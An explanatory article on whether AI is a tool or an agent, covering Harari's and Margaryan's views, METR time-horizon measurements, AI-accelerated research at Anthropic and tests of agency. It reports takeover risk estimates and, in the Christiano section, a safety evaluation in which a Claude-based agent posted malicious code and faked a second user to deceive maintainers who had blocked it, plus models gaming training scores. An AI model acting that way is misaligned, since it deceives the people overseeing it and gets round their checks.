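# The power gap between humans and advanced AI, and whether AI is only a tool

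## What the dispute is about

Hundreds of millions of people use artificial intelligence (AI) that can write, program and hold a conversation, but they disagree about whether it is only a tool. Some think AI may be more powerful than earlier tools, but its effects are still the work of the people who build, sell and use it. Others think that AI has begun to act for itself, that humans are losing power to it, and that most people still see it only as a helpful chatbot. The two sides disagree about who has power now, who is gaining it, and whom to hold responsible for the results.

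The historian Yuval Noah Harari, author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, has done the most to put the second position before the public. "AI is not a tool, it is an agent," he said on The Daily Show. He repeated the claim at Davos in January 2026 with his favourite illustration, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). A knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or commit murder, he said, but AI is a knife that can make that decision by itself. In Jiménez Barca's interview for El País, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), he defined a tool as something over which its holder has full control, and an agent as an entity that makes decisions. By these definitions, being dangerous does not make something an agent. Nuclear energy can destroy a city but does not choose to, whereas a drone with an AI weapon could pick one building over another.

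Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School and visiting fellow at the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted the Daily Show remark to reject it. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) sorts current talk about AI into three framings. People who see AI as a competitor, including Harari, expect it to displace human workers and eventually end human superiority. People who see it as a collaborator speak of human–AI teams, which Margaryan thinks is confused because collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action and moral responsibility. Margaryan defends the third framing, that AI is a tool people use to reach their goals. This view relies on a demanding, humanist idea of agency, in which an agent acts with forethought and intention, regulates its own conduct and reflects on it, and machines currently do none of this.

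Harari and Margaryan define "agent" differently. A drone that selects a building is an agent by Harari's definition but not by Margaryan's, so they would still disagree about whether it is an agent even if they agreed completely about what it does.

### The systems in question

A *language model* is a program that estimates how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next in a text. Developers make one by running huge amounts of text through a neural network, a large web of adjustable numbers, and changing the numbers slightly each time to make the actual next word more probable. To write, a computer picks a word using the estimates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Later rounds of training reward answers that people like or that pass some check. Nobody programs in the rules for translating a sentence or solving an equation. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025),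 in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, stress that people understand little about how such training produced the ability to reason, but add that this does not prove there is a conscious mind or a strategy. Because one system can handle many kinds of tasks, officials often call it general-purpose AI, as in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025).

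A *chatbot*, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that people use through a conversation window. When someone types a message, the software passes the conversation so far to the model, displays the model's continuation and waits for the next message. Chatbots are obliging largely because they are trained on people's ratings of answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Most people know AI in this form. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* cites an international expert report's figure of 700 million weekly users for the leading systems.

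An *AI agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, memory and permissions, so that it can act over many steps. A person states a goal, and a program sends it to the model with a list of possible actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending an email. The model's output names an action, and the program carries it out and sends back the result. This repeats until the output marks the job as finished or the program reaches a limit. In *a bad tool always blames the workman*, Davies (2026) uses macros, the stored sequences of commands in Word and Excel that run at a keystroke, to explain agents to office workers. He expects many of the problems of regulating agents to resemble ones that banks' IT systems have already raised.

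"Agent" in this last sense is a trade term, and its use does not resolve the disagreement between Harari and Margaryan, because a company can sell an AI agent without taking a position on whether it has intentions. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, had already criticized the field for naively borrowing words such as "agent", "goal" and "belief" from conscious human experience.

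### Capability, agency and power

*Capability* is what a system can do when someone sets it a task. *Agency* is the degree to which a system selects and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step direction. People dispute whether a high degree of agency in this sense ever amounts to the full agency that a person has. A system can easily have a lot of capability and little agency, or the reverse. A chess program can beat any human but only proposes a move when asked, while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around a flat unattended for hours but can do very little.

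In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales uses a distinction from philosophy between two kinds of power. *Power-to* is the capacity to bring about a broad range of outcomes. Savings give a person power-to, because the same money can pay for a course, a move to another city or a good lawyer. *Power-over* is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not do. A basketball coach has power over the players, deciding how they train and who plays which position. Bales takes this example from the philosopher Amy Allen to show that power-over can be harmless, because the players consent and the coach uses the power for their benefit. Power-over becomes domination, one of Bales's three forms of disempowerment, only when it is illegitimate.

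An AI system that could design a new drug is very capable, but it has hardly any power of either kind if it has no laboratory, no money and nobody who acts on its output. Anyone who argues from capability to power has to explain how one leads to the other.

### The asymmetry argument and the instrument view

The case for alarm, the *asymmetry argument*, supplies them in five premises:

1. AI capability is outgrowing human capability. On a widening range of tasks, AI systems have caught up with people or passed them.
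2. AI systems increasingly act on their own, over many steps, without a person directing each one.
3. Ordinary access hides both developments. A cheap and obliging chatbot gives its user little idea of what the strongest systems can do, or of how much they do unattended.
4. Delegation and dependence turn capability into power. People hand over tasks and decisions together with the access that the work requires, and after a while they cannot easily take them back.
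5. This weakens human control, meaning people's ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it weakens social stability.

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane describe an "insurmountable intellectual asymmetry" between humans and advanced AI. They think the word "instrument" is falsely comforting, because people who think of AI that way also think they can keep control of it. If AI ever displaces humanity, they expect it to make people gradually obsolete rather than attack them.

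The argument depends on some premises more than others. If the fourth is false, the machines described in the first two are impressive but leave human affairs much as they were. The third is not strictly necessary, because people could lose control knowingly, but it explains why they might fail to correct course in time. The fourth does not require the second. For example, drivers who can no longer find their way without satellite navigation depend on a system with almost no agency. Showing that AI has no intentions of its own therefore does not answer the worry about dependence.

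The *instrument view* is the claim that AI is a tool, so that goals, power and responsibility stay with people. Its defenders can grant the first premise, since cranes outlift people and calculators outcalculate them. They deny the second if it means more than automation. Huahai (2026), in *AI Is a Tool. Using It Well Takes Skill*, points out that a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for the machine, does substantial work with nobody directing each operation, and that a spreadsheet recalculates by itself. People still choose the inputs, examine the results and decide what to do next. On this account, an unpredictable tool is a worse tool, but still a tool. Harari's definition requires full control, so the two sides already disagree about what counts as a tool.

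Huahai was replying to the programmer Rich Hickey, who had argued in October 2026 that language models are not tools because nobody can wield them. Hickey classed them as automation rather than as agents, so "tool" and "agent" may not be the only possibilities.

Defenders of the instrument view mainly deny the fourth premise. They hold that delegation to AI moves power from some people to others, above all to those who own and deploy the systems. Margaryan, citing the philosopher Thomas Fuchs, makes this point against the competitor framing, arguing that what is described as machines taking over agency is really a transfer to the people who design and control them. On the third premise, defenders of the instrument view offer a different explanation, that the friendly interface conceals a business. Samsonov (2026), in *Assigning agency to AI means surrendering your own*, insists that Claude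 is a software product sold by subscription and attributes its popularity partly to its human name. On the fifth premise, defenders can accept that AI does damage, even grave damage, and still blame people and institutions for it.

So the instrument view need not be reassuring. One route to disempowerment that Bales lists is a group of humans using AI to seize power from everybody else, and AI remains a tool throughout that scenario. Defenders of the view can also take dependence seriously. Margaryan warns that people who accept AI as a tool must take care not to rely on it too much, and so concedes a fair part of the fourth premise.

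### Three questions in one word

Someone who says "AI is a tool" may be describing what AI is now, predicting what it will become, or saying how people ought to build and treat it. The first claim requires evidence about existing systems and an agreed definition of "tool." The second is a forecast. The third is about values and policy, so examining present-day software will not settle it.

Margaryan's essay moves between them. Margaryan writes that machines "currently" lack forethought and self-reflection, which limits the claim to the present. The tool framing then returns as a recommendation that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, for which Margaryan cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who want developers to build intelligent tools and not proxies for human agency. That may be excellent advice, but it isn't evidence about what AI is. If anything, it implies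 that developers could make AI into something other than a tool, since otherwise there would be little point in urging them not to.

Harari calls AI an agent but does not conclude that anyone owes it an agent's standing, so he separates the questions more than his slogan suggests. According to *《人类简史》作者赫拉利：现在就应抵制赋予AI权利* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he told a podcast of The Economist that people should start resisting AI rights now, because AI systems may one day argue for their own rights very persuasively. Harari and Margaryan are therefore close on the third question, since both want humans to stay in charge. According to the same report, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, said in 2025 that AI should serve people and should not develop motives, desires and goals of its own. Like Margaryan, Suleyman is saying what AI should be, which leaves open what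 it could become.

### Who holds which view

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, gave a stark warning at the lecture series he hosted in Toronto, which *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) announced for 9 to 11 November. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told the audience superintelligence is closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared human supervision of such a system to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult, and said that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

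The lecturer was Paul Christiano, an architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began by saying that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems would pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do today, and that a person who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. That would be power-over on the largest scale. This definition covers both AI systems seizing the position and people handing it to them. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the next year alone as about one in ten. He also expects AI to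 speed up its own progress, according to *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (Nichols, 2026).

Christiano worries about how models are trained. Developers reward a model for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and he sees models learning to game the score. He gave an example from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In Field's account, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its assigned challenge. When human maintainers blocked it, it set up a second, fake user to persuade them that the code was acceptable. Nobody directed those steps, so the episode bears on the second premise. Christiano's percentages, by contrast, are one expert's judgement, and other experts reject the whole idea. Bales quotes Yann LeCun,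 who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, calling the existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous" in 2023.

Some people who sell AI refuse to call it a tool. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described AI in October 2025 as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and The Stack reported that he was "deeply afraid". *Should we be afraid of AI?* (Ingram, 2025) reproduces a passage in which Clark accused others of spending huge sums to convince the public that AI is just a tool for the economy. Samsonov makes nearly the reverse charge, that Anthropic encourages people to see its product as a someone. Both accusations could be true without settling what AI is.

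Some computer scientists, notably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, agree with the critics of Harari and Clark that AI is an instrument, and argue that it is a normal technology. Others, such as Bales, fit neither camp. Bales takes a takeover seriously enough to work out what would follow from one, but guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

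## How the gap in capability is measured

The asymmetry argument assumes that AI capability is outgrowing human capability. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the usual version of this claim, that the gap is widening, is false on some measures and hard to prove on others. Fast progress narrows the gap where AI is still behind people and widens it only where AI is already ahead. Whether the gap is widening therefore depends largely on what one measures and on how often a system has to succeed before anyone can rely on it.

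### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the most widely cited measure. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled human needs to complete it, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it in detail.

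The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can with the same instructions and software that the AI agents get. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. An agent then attempts every task six times, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the predicted chance of success is

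$p = 1/(1 + (t/T)^b)$

where $b$ controls how steeply success falls off. Only the ratio $t/T$ matters, so the curve works on the logarithm of task length: going from one hour to two lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. When $t$ equals $T$, the chance is exactly one half. $T$ is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR times know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's daily work.

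Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about eleven hours in two years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used more tasks and newer models, found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but only 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Forecasters struggled to keep up with the growth in AI capabilities. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR revisits her forecast from that January, which put the time horizon at 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for its predecessor, released two and a half months earlier. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to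 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks and few hard ones were left to test it on. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure any horizon above 16 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks. The best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that pace, task length would grow by a factor of about 100 in two years, instead of 11.

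The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and estimated the rest. A pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts would make the AI systems look better, raising their horizons by 28 to 47%.

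Equal proportional gains in the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. The early tenfold gain from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the later one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

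### Why reliability changes the picture

A 50% success rate would be too low for a human employee. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of how an agent's success rate depends on the length of the task. The model assumes that the agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute, however long it has already been working. Its chance of success then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 25% chance of completing a 32-hour task, because it must get through two 16-hour stretches without a fatal mistake, and a 71% chance of completing an 8-hour task.

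The AI succeeds 99% of the time on tasks that take $t$ hours, where $0.5^{t/16} = 0.99$. Solving for $t$ gives 16 × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or 0.23 hours, about 14 minutes.

Margondai and colleagues report that the 80% horizon under Ord's model is roughly four times shorter than the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate actually makes it 3.1 times shorter, while Kwa and colleagues measured a drop of about five times. Real agents, then, lose more at 80% than the model predicts. If one chooses $b$ in the logistic formula so that it reproduces the measured drop, the 99% horizon comes out shorter still:

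| Success rate required | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on a logistic curve fitted to the measured 80% drop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 14 minutes | under 5 minutes |

The bottom row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks would ruin the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate. If that is right, the need for high reliability delays automation but doesn't prevent it. Going from 14 minutes to 16 hours takes about six doublings, which is three and a half years at the old rate of one doubling every seven months, but less than two years at the recent rate.

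Ord's model also treats failure as random and equally likely on any task, but METR's data do not fit that assumption. An agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, attempted tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Users who know which tasks the agent does reliably can therefore get a success rate well above 50%, while those who don't are worse off than the average suggests, because retrying a failed task often won't help.

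Benchmarks may overstate what AI can do in real work, which is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimate for the best model of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the horizons in real research work at about 12 and 9 minutes. Even for the same model, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from scores on a different index, but an error in that inference would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. METR itself had also found that agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result and not just whether it passes automatic tests.

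### Paid work, new problems and a combined index

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to ordinary paid work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. An AI agent gets the same project, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. AI did much better that year on GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, which Margondai and colleagues describe. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing who had produced them. They rated the best model's work at least as good as the human expert's on just under half of the tasks, though the graders often disagreed with each other.

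Margondai and colleagues also describe evidence that models have memorized parts of well-known benchmarks, which makes tests with new problems more convincing. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, sets new problems every year. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal standard, but they needed days of computing and people to translate the problems into formal language. A year later the company's Gemini Deep Think worked in ordinary language, within the time limit set for human contestants, and scored 35, a gold-medal standard.

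Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together, so that models that took different tests can be ranked against each other. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, then the leader, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

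A single score hides differences between subjects. When Lee split the results by subject, Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A high score also does not guarantee that a model will do real work well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two that had by then reached the top of Epoch's index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

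Nobody knows how much capability one point on the index represents, either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no interval scale, meaning a scale like Celsius on which each unit represents the same amount. A step from 162 to 166 may be a bigger or smaller improvement than one from 158 to 162. The index can show that one model is ahead of another and that scores are rising faster than before, but not that capability has doubled. Time horizons do have a natural unit, but Fithian's reanalysis shows that a doubling in hours isn't a doubling in ability.

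### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, the gap could grow at an increasing rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR examined this from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

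METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

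Other methods of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the acceleration to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic's models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models alone, because some of the strongest data points come from models that Anthropic has not released.

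Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, and even after seeing it, METR was unsure of the estimate of "about twice".

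In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, worked out what a doubling in the pace of capability progress would imply for individual researchers. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra settles on roughly ten times, because the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve times.

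That figure is sensitive to the assumption. If labour mattered twice as much as experiments, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take about four times the labour instead of about six. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small randomized pilot that measured something narrower, but more directly. Participants tried to make a program for training models run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared a newer AI with an older one on a single task, so it neither confirms nor refutes a tenfold gain over working without AI.

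METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and called it a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Where people still lead

Judgement is the best-documented human advantage in the newest tests. METR's November update included tasks without a checkable answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A plausible reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, which needs a signal of success. A computer can supply that signal instantly for a proof or a program, but it is much harder to get one for the choice of a research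 direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

Margondai and colleagues list five areas where humans have an advantage over AI: staying reliable over long tasks, solving genuinely new problems, knowing when they are wrong, learning from few examples, and doing physical work. Their July 2026 paper relies largely on tests from 2023 to 2025, so some of the list is out of date.

New problems show the gap most clearly. The paper cites ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which people succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts, while leading AI systems scored under 5% when the test appeared in 2025. Its successor, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its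 own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as a new generation of models.

The paper cites two results on long tasks. In a simulated software company, the best agents completed about 30% of 175 tasks. In a comparison with human experts, agents scored about four times as high when both had two hours, but experts scored twice as high when both had 32. The time horizons METR measures have lengthened so much since then that these numbers are probably obsolete, but people may still gain more from extra time than agents do.

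The paper reports that language models tend to state 80 to 100% confidence regardless of their accuracy. That is hard to reconcile with the forecasting results, since a forecaster who was always 90% sure would lose badly. But the Metaculus bots were built for forecasting, and an ordinary chatbot answering an ordinary question may still be overconfident.

The other two human advantages look more secure. A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while language models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. Once in use, the models do not keep learning as people do, because training on new material tends to damage what they learned earlier. A system can also program better than most programmers and still be unable to do simple physical tasks such as clearing a table. Robots completed only 12% of real household tasks, according to the 2026 edition of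 Stanford's AI Index, which the paper cites.

### Speed, copies and parallel work

Benchmarks compare one attempt by a machine with one attempt by a person, which leaves out some of the largest differences between them, including speed and the ability to be copied. A surgeon with twenty years' experience cannot transfer the skill to a colleague overnight, and much of it is lost when the surgeon retires. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane stress that AI models can instantly pass on what they have acquired. This is true of what a model learns in training, because the developer can then run as many copies as the computers allow. But a copy that learns something on the job does not automatically pass it on to the others. Copies also share the same faults, so one copy is a poor check on another's work.

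Doing tasks in parallel does not lengthen an AI's time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each do one. But plenty of valuable work can be divided this way, and an AI with a one-hour horizon could do all the parts at once.

Repetition can also make up for unreliability when answers are easy to check. If an agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is 1 − 0.5^7, or over 99%. A program that can recognize the right answer can then pick it out. This works well for mathematics and code, where a computer can do the checking, but badly where a person has to read all seven attempts. Repetition also fails on tasks like the third that GPT-5 got wrong every time.

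On a long project whose steps depend on each other, one worker who is ten times as fast is worth more than ten workers at normal speed. Cotra notes that a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much valuable work done as one person, because people have to coordinate and wait for each other. A researcher who could think, read and write ten times as fast would not have this problem.

Who can buy this speed and parallel work also matters. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's estimate that AI companies use roughly 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as members of the public do. This is a gap between some people and others, as defenders of the instrument view would expect.

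### The "IQ 1000" argument

El Louadi and Ben Romdhane try to express the whole gap in a single number. They write that when AI reaches the equivalent of an IQ of 1000 or more, it will have a million times human problem-solving capacity, and people will account for 0.0001% of the total capacity and become irrelevant. In their view, people would still be competitors if AI had the equivalent of an IQ of 200.

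IQ cannot measure the gap between humans and advanced AI, because an IQ score describes where a person ranks within a population. Psychologists set the average at 100 and usually set the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. Someone with an IQ of 130 is therefore two standard deviations above average and scores higher than about 98% of people. An IQ of 1000 would be 60 standard deviations above average. On the bell curve that the tests assume, about one person in 10^784 would have such a score, but only about 10^11 people have ever lived. Even an IQ of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, so too few people are alive for that score to be meaningful.

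Ratios of IQ scores aren't meaningful either. A person with an IQ of 130 isn't 1.3 times as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 100. If psychologists had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 700 and 500, and the ratio would be 1.4 even though neither person had changed. An IQ of 1000 therefore does not mean ten times average intelligence, let alone a million times. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane partly concede this at the end of their paper, where they call IQ a specific metric of performance on tests that leaves out other forms of intelligence.

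They give no derivation for the million, and 0.0001% is only one millionth written as a percentage. It isn't clear whose capacity they are multiplying. If they mean one person's, and if such capacities add up, then eight billion people together would have 8,000 times the capacity of the AI. Its owners could make up that difference by running 8,000 copies, without any rise in IQ.

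## When an AI system counts as an agent

The second premise of the asymmetry argument is that AI systems increasingly act on their own. Whether this is true depends partly on what happens when an AI agent runs, and partly on how much a system has to do to count as acting.

### One run, step by step

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, describes an agent that buys cinema tickets. If a user asked such an agent for a film on Friday evening for less than £15, a run might go as follows.

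1. The user's request becomes the goal. It sets a day and a price limit but names no film, cinema or time.
2. The model writes a plan: look up what is showing, compare the reviews with films the user has liked before, then buy a seat.
3. The model's output names a tool and what to enter into it, here a search of the Friday listings. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, carries out the search.
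4. The harness adds the listings to the text that the model works from. The best-reviewed film has sold out.
5. The model revises the plan. Its next output drops that film and requests a seat for another one across town.
6. The run stops when the model's output marks the job as finished, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the middle of an agent's run as a cycle of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. This cycle separates an agent from a workflow, in which a programmer has fixed the order of the steps beforehand. A ticket-buying workflow would get stuck if the film were sold out, unless the programmer had planned for that.

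In this example people supply the goal, the price limit, the tools and the payment card. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, add that people clarify the task and authorize any action that needs approval. The system chooses the film, the cinema, the order of the steps and what to do about the sold-out showing. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same division: the user sets the goal, while the AI determines the means and deals directly with outside systems, for instance to make a payment. As Chai and Railton point out, people often cannot specify every step in advance, and nobody would use a driverless taxi if passengers had to spell out every action on the way.

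The payment card creates another problem, because it can pay for an annual membership as well as a £14 ticket. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes an agent's capability from its authority. An agent that can spend money does not have permission to spend it for every goal. Existing software checks which user a program is running for and which operations that user may perform, but it has no good way to tie a permission to the purpose it was granted for.

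The same model can also have more or less agency depending on its harness. If the harness waits for the user to click "approve" before every action, the user decides which of the system's proposals go ahead. Without these pauses, the same model buys the ticket unattended. Companies have commercial reasons to remove the pauses.

### Three tests and four cases

People who disagree about whether AI systems are agents often apply different tests. Three of these tests give quite different results for a thermostat, a chess engine, a chatbot and a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software).

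Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research propose a functional test. A system has functional agency if it can generate actions towards an objective using information from its environment, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The researchers exclude thermostats, which don't meet the last two conditions. If an electrician wired a heating system backwards, so that the signal for "heat" cooled the room, a person would soon notice and turn the dial the other way. A thermostat would keep sending the "heat" signal as the room got colder, because it has no model of what its signal does.

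The paper gives a language model a modest rating. The model's responses depend on the conversation so far, it has learned correlations between prompts and responses, and it adapts to the conversation without changing its internal parameters. The paper does not rate a chess engine, which is harder to place. An engine calculates what would follow from each possible move, so it has an excellent model of outcomes, but only in chess. If bishops suddenly moved like knights, an engine with the old rules built in would keep following them until a programmer updated it. A coding agent meets all three conditions because it runs its program, reads the error message and writes something different.

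*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses a longer list of criteria from Bommarito and colleagues: a goal, perception, action, repetition, adaptation and a defined stopping condition. A thermostat meets the first four, at least in a minimal sense, but it doesn't adapt and has no defined stopping condition.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer a graded test. They score a system from 0 to 5 on four scales:

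- *Autonomy* is how far it can act without outside direction or control.
- *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. A simulated world counts least, a world that the system reaches only through people counts more, and the physical world counts most.
- *Goal complexity* runs from one simple goal, pursued directly, to many subgoals that the system has to balance and put in order. At the top of the scale, a system generates goals of its own.
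- *Generality* is the range of tasks it can handle.

The humanist test, which underlies Margaryan's view, is whether a system has forethought, intention, self-regulation and self-reflection. The psychologist Albert Bandura used much the same list to describe human agency.

| | Functional test | Graded test: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality | Humanist test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Fails | 1, 3, 1, 1 | Fails |
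| Chess engine | Passes within the rules of chess | 3, 1, 2, 1 | Fails |
| Chatbot | Passes weakly | 2, 2, 3, 3 | Fails |
| Coding agent | Passes | 3, 3, 4, 3 | Fails, though its behaviour resembles much of what the test requires |

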